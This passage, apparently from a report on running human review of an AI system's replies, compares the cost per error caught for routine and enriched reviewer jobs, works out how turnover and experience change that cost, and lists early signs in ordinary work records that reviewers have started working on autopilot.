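The $73 figure is also much less certain than it looks, because even with 35 reviewers per design, a measured gain of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the true gain is 17 points, each additional error caught costs about $43. If it is 3 points, each costs about $240. A company that loses $1,000 on every missed error can adopt the design anyway, but one that loses $100 might want a larger trial first.

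The test should also compare enrichment with other ways to spend the money. Routine review at 50 replies an hour would cost $400 per 1,000 replies. If the slower pace alone raised detection to 70%, each additional error caught would cost only $33. Alternatively, a second routine reviewer could check all 1,000 replies for another $333. If she caught 60% of the eight errors the first reviewer missed, each would cost about $69 to catch, slightly less than with enrichment. But those errors are probably harder to spot, and if she caught only three, each would cost $111.

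### When enrichment reduces turnover

The costs so far exclude recruiting and training replacements. Suppose 60% of routine reviewers and 30% of enriched reviewers leave each year, and each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year. If replacing someone costs $3,000, turnover adds 0.60 × $3,000 ÷ 1,500 = $1.20 an hour to routine review and $0.60 an hour to enriched review.

| Cost of replacing one reviewer | Routine, per 1,000 replies | Enriched, per 1,000 replies | Each further error caught |
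|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $333 | $480 | $73 |
| $3,000 | $353 | $492 | $69 |
| $10,000 | $400 | $520 | $60 |

Halving turnover saves money, but not nearly enough to pay for this enriched job. The savings would cover it only if replacing a reviewer cost $55,000, which is hard to imagine for people who check short replies at $20 an hour. Lower turnover matters more in specialised work, where a replacement may take months to find and train.

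Experienced reviewers may also be worth more. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that people who labelled data over weeks and months got faster with experience, but the quality of their work didn't improve. If staying longer raised the speed of reviewers in the enriched job from 50 to 55 replies an hour, 1,000 replies would cost $436 and each further error about $52. In this example, the extra speed would save more than halving turnover would, even if each replacement cost $10,000. The study covered only simple labelling tasks, so reviewers of complicated cases might also become more accurate with experience.

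### Early signs of trouble

The company doesn't have to wait six months to notice that something is going wrong. Several changes in ordinary records can suggest that reviewers have stopped reading closely, though each also has an innocent explanation:

| Early sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs of one answer | Similar replies arrived together | Give some of the same replies to another reviewer in a different order |
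| Fewer comments | The AI system's replies have improved | See whether she still comments on inserted errors |
| Faster decisions on hard replies | She has learned where mistakes usually occur | Compare how many inserted errors she catches in fast and slow decisions |
| Fewer questions about the instructions | Earlier answers settled the unclear cases | Ask her to explain how she would decide a new one |

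The students who labelled Setswana tweets began to give longer runs of the same label. This was part of the evidence that they had begun to work on autopilot, but a change in the mix of tweets could also have lengthened the runs. The programmers who reviewed AI agents' code wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, which could mean that the code had improved or that they were checking it less carefully.

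Very fast decisions deserve more suspicion. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, the fastest quarter of choices took less than 10.6 seconds and split almost evenly between the two documents, while slower choices leaned towards one of them. But a 10.6-second limit would make no sense for a two-line reply, so the company should compare each reviewer with her own earlier times on similar replies.

The fourth sign is that the tutors brought up their reviewing less and less in weekly meetings as the semester went on. Faas and colleagues connect this with the tutors' view that reviewing wasn't really part of their job.

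A trial makes these signs easier to interpret, because both groups review the same mix of replies. If both groups start commenting less in the same week, the replies have probably changed. If only the routine group comments less, and it also starts to miss more inserted errors, the job is a more likely cause.
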